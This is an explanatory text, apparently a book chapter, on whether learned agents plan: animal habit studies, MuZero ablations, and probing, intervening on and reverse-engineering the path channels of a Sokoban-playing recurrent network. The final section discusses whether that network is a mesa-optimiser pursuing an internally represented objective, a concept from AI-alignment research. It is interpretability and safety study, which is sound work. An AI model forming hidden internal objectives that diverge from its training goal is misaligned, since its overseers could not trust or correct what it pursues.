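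Planning is also vulnerable to errors in the learned model. If the model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake makes every later prediction wrong, the chance of predicting 20 steps correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Stored values don't have this problem because they come from rewards the agent actually received. When the environment is stable and the agent has plenty of experience, stored values can be more accurate than a plan.

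Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain uses whichever system gives the less uncertain estimates. They linked planning to the prefrontal cortex and habits to the dorsolateral striatum. Early in training, stored values are unreliable, and a planner makes better use of limited experience because a single observation about the maze can inform the value of many routes. With more training the stored values become accurate, but the planner still has to take shortcuts in its calculations, so control passes to habit, which would explain why highly trained rats keep pressing.

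*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* offers a rival account based on time, in which an animal deliberates only if the likely improvement in its choice is worth the delay. Both accounts are meant to explain the effect of long training, so failures to find that effect in people weaken the support for both. Iguchi et al.'s result is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty account in particular, because their rats were insensitive to devaluation after only two days, when the planner should have controlled their behavior. The time account better explains why people fall back on habits when they have to hurry.

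### When planning helps artificial agents

If planning is much more flexible, artificial agents with a planner should gain a lot from using it, especially in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* with MuZero, which uses tree search for three purposes. The search produces improved choices that the policy network learns to imitate, selects moves during training, and selects moves when the finished agent plays. They turned these uses off in various combinations on eight tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, small-board Go, simulated robot control and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On their scale, 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full system.

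| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training only) | 46.7 |
| To produce choices for the policy to imitate | 68.5 |
| To select moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these and in the final test | 100 |

An agent that had planned throughout its training could stop planning and keep about 90 per cent of its performance. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, searching during the final test raised performance by 7.4 percentage points. Search at that stage helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The policy had already absorbed most of the benefit of planning during training, as it would for a cleaning robot that simulates its trips overnight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as one of MuZero's main lessons: search improves what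 the network learns from, and the better network improves later searches.

These agents were tested on the same tasks they had trained on, so their scores are little evidence of how well they adapt to change. To test adaptation, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new mazes. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulated continuations per move, then performance dropped sharply as errors in the model accumulated. Planning helped more when they replaced the learned model with the game's real rules, particularly for agents trained on few mazes. Even then, performance levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

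A perfect model wasn't enough because the search also relied on MuZero's learned policy to choose which moves to explore, and on its learned value estimates to rate the positions where the search stopped. When Hamrick and colleagues kept the real rules but had the agents try every move in turn, performance collapsed. The value estimates were badly wrong for moves the policy rarely made, and the search kept selecting those moves.

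The planner in the café example has the same weakness if it can search only part of the way. If it searches three steps ahead, the café is seven steps away, and it uses the stored value of 10 to rate the point where the search stops, it will make the same mistake as the habit. Planning adapts quickly when the agent's model is right about the change and the search reaches far enough for the change to affect the choice. In the animal experiments, the choices were only a few steps long and the rats had already learned the food's new value, but MuZero had neither advantage in an unfamiliar maze.

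### Heuristics that look flexible

Hamrick and colleagues challenge the case for planning. They conclude that planning can't do much to help an agent whose policy and values don't carry over to new situations, and that the agent may not need a model if they do.

A heuristic can work surprisingly well in new environments. One participant in the discussion under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* gives the example of keeping a hand on the right-hand wall of a maze. This rule needs no map and finds the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected, including mazes the agent has never seen. Someone watching the agent solve one new maze after another might easily conclude that it plans.

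Training on varied situations can produce rules like this, because details that vary between situations become part of the network's input. A cleaning robot trained on a single board can succeed with the rule "go up, then right". One trained on thousands of boards with the walls in different places might learn "head for the charger and go around anything in the way", and would then handle most new boards without comparing routes. It could even pass a devaluation test. If some chargers in training were broken and marked with a red light, the robot could learn to ignore those with a red light. It would then change course as soon as a charger's light turned red, as a planner would.

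Ashton and Franklin discuss the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that heuristics work well when they match their environment and can fail when they don't. The right-hand rule fails when the goal is beside a free-standing block in the middle of the maze, since the agent can follow the outer wall forever without reaching the block. An agent following the rule also takes the long way round even after learning that the exit is just around the corner to the left, because the rule doesn't use that information.

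The changes that make a heuristic fail tend to break a connection that held throughout training while leaving the familiar cues in place. For example, the robot's charger might be broken but show no red light, and the robot might know this only because it approached from another direction yesterday and found out. Or a wall might block the usual route far from the starting point, so that going around it at the last moment takes much longer than choosing the other route from the start. The robot has to take something distant into account when choosing its current move, and a rule about nearby obstacles isn't enough for that.

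The agent also needs a fair chance to learn about the change, since a planner with an outdated model will fail too. In the lever experiments, the rats learned about the food while away from the lever. Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that many people who seemed to be acting out of habit still wanted the reward or hadn't understood that it had changed. A robot that keeps returning to a broken charger may likewise be planning with a model that doesn't include the fault.

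## Behavioural tests of model-free agents

Testing from behaviour whether an agent plans requires problems on which simple rules do badly. Guez and colleagues used puzzles with a new layout every time and mistakes that cannot be undone. They trained agents on several such puzzles, and most of their evidence comes from Sokoban.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer win. Other mistakes take longer to show. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward, but that box may block the only route for another, and a wall may occupy the spot where the player would have to stand to push the first box clear. A good player therefore works out the order of the pushes before making the first.

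Guez and colleagues used computer-generated levels of 10 × 10 squares, with four boxes and a wall around the edge. An agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move. Memorising the answers wasn't practical, because the player and boxes can be arranged in about 3.3 million ways in a single level with 40 open squares, and the agents trained on up to 900,000 levels before being tested on new ones.

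### The DRC network and its training

The DRC consists mainly of ConvLSTM layers, which combine the sliding filters of an image-processing network with a memory. Each layer keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board. It updates a square's numbers using the picture of the level, the square's old numbers and those of its neighbours. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them three times, or for three "ticks", before each move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. It also keeps its memory between moves, so a calculation that starts on the first move can continue on the second.

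The network has no built-in simulator or search tree. Its structure does suit planning, because it repeats the same calculation, as value iteration does, and its memory is laid out like a map. But unlike a value iteration network, it has no parts reserved for planning, so training determines what each part does.

The training method, called *actor-critic*, is the policy-gradient update with the network's own value estimate as the baseline. The policy is the actor, and the value estimate is the critic. Suppose the critic's estimate for a position is 6 points. The agent pushes a box onto a target, which earns 1 point, and the critic's estimate for the new position is 8. Ignoring discounting and the penalty for the move, the push gives an estimated total of 1 + 8 = 9 points, three more than the first estimate, so training makes that push more likely in that position. It also raises the critic's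 estimate for the first position towards 9. In practice, the method sums the rewards from up to 20 moves before adding the critic's estimate. Training does not reward the network for predicting what a different push would have led to.

### Scores on new levels

Guez and colleagues proposed three signs that an agent is planning: it copes with situations it hasn't met before, it learns from fairly little data, and it does better when it has more time to compute. The first sign relies on the argument from variety, and the second on the idea that the rules of a game are quicker to learn than the value of every position.

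On new Sokoban levels of ordinary difficulty, the networks solved these percentages:

| Network | Design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Repeated layers with a memory for each square | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | Deep image-processing network without memory | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | Shallower, also without memory | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Simulates future moves with a learned model | 21 | 84 |
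| LSTM | Repeated layers with a memory but no map layout | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | Built-in value iteration | 12 | 56 |

The three designs with built-in planning machinery scored well below the general image-processing networks, though I2A's designers had earlier reported 90 per cent for it under somewhat different training conditions. Value iteration networks do well when the map stays the same while the agent moves across it, but in Sokoban every push changes the map. On a plain navigation task, the value iteration network solved 80 per cent of the mazes after a million steps, while the DRC solved 30 per cent. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent and the value iteration network 97 per cent.

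To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues limited the number of training levels and compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. If the networks were memorising answers, one might expect DRC(3,3) to have the larger gap, since it has more room to store them. With 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the training levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a small collection, unlike a large one, may not include enough easy levels for an agent to get started.

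Agents that had seen only four-box levels were then tested on levels with seven boxes. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 per cent of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 per cent. I2A's previously reported loss on the same kind of test was 34 per cent.

The medium levels were those that a trained small DRC, whose memory was erased at every move, had failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard levels were those that a trained DRC(3,3) had failed to solve in ten attempts, so "hard" here means hard for a network of this kind. The best agents solved 95 per cent of the medium levels and 80 per cent of the hard ones. The agent tested on the hard levels was DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and runs them once per move, so running the layers several times per move is not essential. A tree-search program guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent of the hard levels, but it took 10 hours, compared with less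 than 48 minutes for DRC(9,1).

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the main experiment, training their networks on ordinary levels only. After two billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99.3 per cent of new ordinary levels and the ResNet solved 97.9 per cent. The gap was much wider on medium levels, where the DRC solved 76.6 per cent and the ResNet 59.4 per cent, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many weights. The ordinary levels were evidently too easy to show the difference between the two networks.

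### Time to think

To test for the third mark, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture and the weights stayed the same meanwhile, so an agent could benefit only from further computation. The DRC's success rate on medium levels rose by about 5 per cent, while an LSTM without the map layout did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7 per cent when the agent stood still for six steps. On levels that the agent solved only after standing still, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without the pause. In one such level, it moved one box aside, then permanently cut off a third box while pushing a second towards its target. After standing still for six steps, it began with the second box and left room for the others. Levels that needed more thinking time tended to have longer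 solutions.

The agents in these experiments normally had no option to stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agents sometimes walked in a loop instead, returning to the same square without touching a box. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1 points, so the loops look like a fault that training should have removed. But most of them started in the first five moves of a level, when the agent has the most to work out, which suggests that they were not just confusion. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps eliminated about three quarters of these early loops. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the agent stand still just as a loop was about to start, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then spent at least 30 moves, about the length of a typical solution, on the path it had originally taken after the loop.

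They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more loops standing still replaced, while the total time the agents spent looping and standing still stayed about the same. Readings from the network's activations suggest that this time was used to work out future box moves, because the network's representation of those moves became accurate about 60 per cent faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them.

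Hanna and Corrado had found it puzzling that reward would ever favour a step that only gives the agent time to think. In Sokoban, it favoured such steps even though they lose points. A four-step loop loses only 0.4 points, while finishing a level gains 10, so looping increases total reward if it prevents enough early blunders. The agent learned to stop and think from reward alone, which is probably the most striking behavioural evidence in the Sokoban studies.

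The benefit of extra time doesn't show how the network uses that time, because a heuristic computed over many steps would benefit too. For example, the network could mark a few squares per tick, starting with the corners where a box gets stuck, then the squares along a wall from which a box can only reach those corners, and so on. This would prevent many blunders without comparing any courses of action.

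Some results also fit poorly with a general search. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps, although the same can happen to a planner with a faulty model, as it did to MuZero in unfamiliar mazes. The thinking time a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on larger boards. Its final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so they had to replace them with a simpler read-out of the next move. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions, some with three to four times the area of the training boards. It also solved zigzag levels, in which the agent moves boxes along a long winding corridor, up to a size of 15 × 15. It failed at 16 × 16 and above, however much thinking time it had. Whatever method the network learned was therefore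 limited, since a person who had solved the smaller version would need no new idea for the larger one.

### The two-step task

Psychologists have a much smaller test of planning, the *two-step task*. Suppose two ferries leave a harbour every morning. The red one usually goes to the north island and the blue one to the south island, but on three days in ten the wind sends a ferry to the other island. Each island has a slot machine, and the chances of winning change slowly over time. One day a traveller takes the red ferry, ends up on the south island and wins. A traveller who simply repeats choices that led to a win will take the red ferry again, while one who plans will take the blue ferry, because it usually goes to the south island.

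| Yesterday on the red ferry | Repeats what paid off | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| North island, won | Red | Red |
| South island, won | Red | Blue |
| North island, lost | Blue | Blue |
| South island, lost | Blue | Red |

These are tendencies, and experimenters look for them over many trials. (In the original task, people also choose between two machines on each island.)

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave a simplified version of the task to a small recurrent network. In each episode of ten trials, one island paid out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the better island changed at random between episodes. The network received its last action and the resulting reward as part of its input. Wang and colleagues trained the weights with an actor-critic method over many episodes, then froze them. The agent could then adapt to a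 new episode only through its activations, which could carry information from recent trials. Its choices followed the planner's pattern. When the experimenters removed the reward from its input, it did no better than chance.

The paper calls this *meta-reinforcement learning*. Slow model-free training of the weights produces a second, faster learning procedure that runs in the activations and can be quite different from the first. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, found the same pattern in eight separately trained networks. They proposed that the brain might work similarly, with dopamine training the prefrontal cortex to learn on its own.

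But the planner's pattern does not require planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already simulated two strategies that produce it without looking ahead. The first amounts to four rules on a slip of paper:

- Won in the north: take red.
- Won in the south: take blue.
- Lost in the north: take blue.
- Lost in the south: take red.

These rules reproduce the last column of the table exactly. An agent can learn them by ordinary model-free training, without predicting where a ferry will go, if it treats yesterday's result as part of today's situation. Under these rules, nothing before yesterday affects the choice, which gives us a way to test for them. Wang and colleagues (2018) looked five trials back and found that earlier results still had some influence, so their networks weren't following these four rules.

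The second strategy is harder to detect. The agent keeps a running estimate of which island is currently better and follows a fixed rule of taking red if it is the north and blue if it is the south. The influence of older results on the estimate fades gradually, as it does for a planner. In a version of the task with clearer differences between the islands, Akam and colleagues found that a simple habit won on 59 per cent of trials and a planner on 65 per cent. The running-estimate strategy did about as well as the planner, so training would reward it about as strongly as planning.

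Wang and colleagues (2016) suspected that their own network worked in roughly this way. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and compared their choices, trial by trial, with what each strategy predicts. The choices matched the running estimate rather than planning, and the match grew closer with more training. So the best-known model-free network that behaves like a planner on this task probably applies a fixed rule to a well-chosen summary of recent events.

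The original task also gives an agent little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations of it, the planner and the simple habit both won on about 56 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) likewise concludes that planning doesn't improve performance on the original task.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task in which the experimenters occasionally reverse the routes, so that the red ferry starts going mostly south. The rule "after winning in the north, take red" is then wrong until the routes change back. This version is better at detecting an animal that has learned a fixed rule, but a network trained through thousands of reversals could keep track of both the better island and the current routes. There are only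 four combinations, so the network could learn the right ferry for each and make the same choices as a planner.

### What else could explain the Sokoban results

No such list could cover Sokoban, so its results are more informative. But the plain convolutional network, which had no memory and no repeated layers, solved 92 per cent of the ordinary levels. The scores don't show whether this is because most of those levels don't require planning or because a deep enough stack of ordinary layers can plan, as the constructions for transformers suggest.

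Part of the DRC's ability to handle new levels can be explained without planning. The network applies the same filters to every square, so whatever it learns about one corner applies to all corners, in any level and with any number of boxes. That would help with new layouts, small training sets and extra boxes. But shared filters can't fully explain the results, because DRC(1,1) also has them and its performance fell far more when the number of boxes increased. The additional layers and ticks of DRC(3,3) are useful, but the network could be using them to compare routes or to apply more elaborate rules about which pushes are safe.

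The DRC plans by the behavioural standard that Guez and colleagues chose, at least over moderate distances. Bush and colleagues' three conditions are stricter because they concern what happens inside the network. An agent that walks in a loop at the start of a level could be meeting all three conditions, or it could instead be marking dangerous squares, and in either case an observer would see the same loop followed by the same sensible first push.

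## Plans found inside a Sokoban-playing network

A network that plans should represent a box's route before the box moves, whereas one that only marks dangerous squares need not. Bush and colleagues looked for such routes in the activations of a DRC they had trained themselves. It had three layers and ran three ticks per move. After training on 8 × 8 boards for 250 million moves, it solved 97.3 per cent of new ordinary levels.

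### Reading the activations with probes

In each layer, the DRC keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and nobody assigned these numbers a meaning in advance. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from such numbers. For each possible answer, Bush and colleagues' basic probe multiplies a square's 32 numbers by a separate set of weights and adds the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, it has only 160 weights. The probe has to be this simple because a powerful classifier might solve part of the puzzle itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

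The probes answered two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next enter this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right onto a target, the correct answers to the second question are "right" for the box's square, "right" for the next square and "never" for the target. The answers depend on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could fill them in only after it had finished each level. They trained the probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others.

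The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could give that answer everywhere and usually be right without finding a single route. Bush and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro F1. It runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives the five answers equal weight however rare they are. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, without access to the network. These are the scores for the network's second layer:

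| Question | What the probe sees | Network's activations | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The activations for a single square contain information about the future that isn't visible on the board around it, so the network must have computed that information and stored it there. The comparison can't show how the network computed it. A probe that sees only nine squares of the board can't follow a long corridor, so a network that used elaborate rules to guess where boxes usually go would beat it too.

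Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list, with one entry for each of the next ten moves. Probes with 10,240 weights that read a whole layer predicted these moves only a little better than probes that read the board. The network's plan is therefore more like a set of moves tied to squares on the board than a list of moves in order.

### Watching a plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until they met. Computer scientists call this *bidirectional search*. It suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

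Some paths also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One box could reach no other target, and the arrows for the other box soon changed to lead to a different target.

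The researchers also altered levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, new arrows led around it in all five levels tested. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed to use it in three levels out of five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. These levels were made by hand and chosen as illustrations, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

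To measure the effect of extra time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows in all three layers matched the agent's later moves better and better. This alone doesn't show that the plans were improving, because the score measures only how well the arrows match those moves, and it could also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan.

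A test with corridors links the extra ticks to better choices. In each level, one box stands beside a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first. Bush and colleagues made 80 of these levels for each of four corridor lengths.

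| Length of corridor | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps needed to solve at least half the levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the first arrows led the agent to push the near box onto the target. While the agent stood still, a path for the agent grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the arrows changed and the agent pushed the near box aside. This took longer when the distance was greater, just as value iteration needs another pass for each extra cell between the agent and the goal.

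This result is hard to explain by a rule that marks squares as dangerous based on the walls around them, because filling the near target is safe only if the agent has nothing left to do at the far end.

### Changing the plan

A network could contain a readable plan that has no effect on its moves. A *causal intervention* tests for this by changing the activations that encode the plan and checking whether behaviour changes as it should if the plan guides the network's moves.

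Bush and colleagues built 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Rotating and reflecting the boards gave them 200 levels of each type. Left alone, the agent took the short option. The researchers then edited the plan using the weights that the probes had learned. They added the weights for "never" to the network's activations at every square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction they wanted. The intervention succeeded if the agent went on to solve the level the long way. For comparison, they added random numbers of similar overall size. The table gives success rates as percentages:

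| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The strongest evidence is the box result at the third layer, where random numbers almost never worked. The comparison for the agent's route is less clear, because random numbers succeeded 27.8 per cent of the time on average across five sets. The standard deviation was 37.9 points, so some sets must have diverted the agent often. Perhaps almost any disturbance along a path can make the agent leave it. The probe weights still consistently did far better.

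Another experiment made the agent play better, so its effect is harder to explain as disturbance. Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, and without extra time the agent failed all of them. They then added an arrow for the agent stepping into the mouth of the corridor, as if the path planned from the far end had already reached that point. The agent then solved levels that it otherwise failed. The arrow concerned only where the agent would walk, but it also changed what the agent did with the box, so the network can adjust one part of a plan to fit another.

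All of these levels were simple and made by hand. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on a separately trained DRC in about 24,000 situations from hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box at a single square changed the agent's behaviour accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Changing the agent's own planned direction had much less effect, succeeding in 7.1 per cent of cases by the first measure and 20.7 per cent by the second. The boxes' routes evidently matter most, and the agent's walking largely follows from them.

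The agent tended not to follow a change to its plan that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. A network that carried out whatever route was in its activations would not avoid the bad plan or replace it with a better one.

### During training and in other networks

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more levels it solved when given five extra steps. Both measures rose together. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, since many abilities improve at once early in training, but it fits the results of the interventions.

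The researchers found similar plans in two DRCs of other shapes. One had a single layer that ran nine times per move, and the other had nine layers that each ran once. The agent therefore doesn't need to run a layer more than once per move to plan, although the nine-layer network took more moves to arrive at its plans.

Bush and colleagues also examined a ResNet, which has no memory and no repeated layers. Probes decoded the boxes' routes most accurately at about the tenth of its 24 layers, and the agent's own route at about the sixteenth. The network may therefore compute where the boxes should go before it computes the agent's path. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the ResNet had a complete plan by its tenth layer. Steering the network worked best at the first layer, even though later layers held more accurate plans, and the researchers could only guess why. These results are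 preliminary, but they bear on Garfinkel's doubt about whether a single pass through a network's layers could amount to planning, because something very like a plan forms during that pass, at least on a small board.

The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is weaker. The agent moves around a 13 × 13 maze, eating food and avoiding ghosts. The probe for the agent's direction that had worked in Sokoban found almost nothing in a DRC trained on this game. After some experimenting, Bush and colleagues found that probes could partly read which squares the agent would visit in its next 16 moves. The predicted squares tended to form paths, often towards a pill or an edible ghost. But the scores were fairly low, and the researchers did not test whether changing these plans would change the agent's behaviour. They think the network's real plans only partly match what they were looking for. Researchers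 can use a probe to find only what they think to look for, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a network has no plan.

### Path channels

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of that process through the weights of the DRC from their 2024 study. Its three layers contain 96 *channels* in total, each a map with one number for every square of the board.

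The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that most had a recognisable meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They called the 59 channels that hold parts of routes *path channels*. Twenty of these concern boxes, ten concern the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the other 37 channels, and the rest hold such things as the agent's next move and the positions of targets. Anyone who knows what the channels mean can read most of the plan without a probe.

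Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first push is over, the network transfers the second to a short-term channel.

The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so the network copies values from a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, one square higher. Other channels then pick out the planned move at the agent's current square, and the final layers turn that move into an action.

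### How the network extends and prunes a route

The network builds its routes using its convolution filters. Taufeeque and colleagues call the ones that lengthen routes *plan extension kernels*. The process has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. **Starting.** Filters that respond to boxes and targets place short pieces of route beside them.
2. **Extending.** In a "box right" channel, one filter copies a strong value to the next square on the right, which is where a box ends up when the agent pushes it right. Another copies the value to the left, to the square the box would have come from. Routes therefore grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker filters pass values between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn a corner. Because they are weaker, routes tend to go straight until something stops them.
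3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension filters spread these along a route just as they spread positive ones, so a route that hits a wall fades from the wall backwards.
4. **Competing.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so that one direction wins.

The filters that extend routes contain part of a *transition model*, a description of how actions change the environment. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, which the network learned from reward alone.

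One of the researchers' examples shows the four parts working together. A box and a target stand at opposite corners of an open area, so the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are the same length. Tick numbers in the table count from the start of the level.

| Tick | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both routes are already partly visible. On the box's square, "down" and "right" have similar values. |
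| 3 to 5 | The routes grow from both ends. Some filters extend them in a straight line and others add the corners, while signals from the target and obstacles stop them from growing too far. |
| 6 | "Down" wins on the box's square. |
| 7 and 8 | The extension filters spread the result along the route, and the plan settles on down, then right. |

In this network, the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do, which breaks the tie, and competition then turns the small advantage into a clear win. As an illustration with invented numbers and an invented rule, suppose that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and that each tick doubles both values and subtracts the other one. The values become 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24. The gap triples on every tick, and on the fourth "right" falls below zero, which settles the choice.

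When the researchers set the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so competition between the channels normally selects the route.

In a more complicated 20 × 20 level, the network had to back out of a dead end. A route growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned when it met a wall, and ran into a second wall. Negative values then spread back from the second wall and weakened the route, until the other branch at the junction took over and led to the box. To check that the negative values were responsible, Taufeeque and colleagues forced them to be positive, and the plan then went straight through the wall.

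The researchers repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route was fading next to a negative value. Forcing the value to be positive stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. They point out that the short-term channels also use negative values to choose between competing directions and to avoid stuck boxes, which could explain the lower figure.

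### Testing the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their stored values should do more damage than erasing those of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored values of selected channels and let the network recompute them from the current picture of the board, so those channels couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next.

| Channels wiped | Number | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
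|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, because wiping more channels might do more damage whatever they contain. In that comparison, wiping path channels did about four times as much harm as wiping other channels. But the other channels clearly contribute something, and the researchers believe they hold mostly short-term information, including some used by rules of thumb for choosing moves.

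Editing the channels directly also changed behaviour more reliably than editing them through probes. Direct edits to the box channels made the agent take a different action chosen by the researchers in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits through a probe. For the agent channels, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan. In general, a probe can predict behaviour well even if it relies partly on information that the network doesn't use to produce that behaviour.

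The explanation also helped the researchers correct the network's failure on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer, and on large boards a plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, where it never needed to extend a plan much further. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the stored state by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end. (The main text of the paper gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but according to the appendix that setting left the plan stuck in a loop.) The network's method could evidently handle larger boards than its weights allowed, although the correction works only up to a point.

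To check whether other networks learn the same method, the researchers trained four more DRCs from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and filters that extend plans in both directions, and most showed clear competition between directions. The method is therefore not limited to one training run, though it may still be particular to this design, because all five networks had the same architecture and trained on the same game.

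### The claim to have found a mesa-optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their DRC network settles whether there are *agentic* mesa-optimisers, which pursue a goal by acting in an environment. They cite its internal planning process and what they describe as its learned value function.

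The evidence for the planning process is strong. The network builds several possible routes, drops those that run into obstacles and selects among the rest. In 2024, the same group, Taufeeque and colleagues, distinguished having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans and selecting the one with the best predicted outcome. They found a plan but no sign of several plans at once or of a way to choose between them, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. The example with two routes shows the network forming more than one plan and choosing between them.

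It is less clear that the network has a value function. The path channels behave somewhat like estimates of how good each push would be, since targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network usually settles on the direction with the higher value. But the agent loses 0.1 points with every move, so an accurate estimate of reward would be lower for a longer route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels leave out this penalty.

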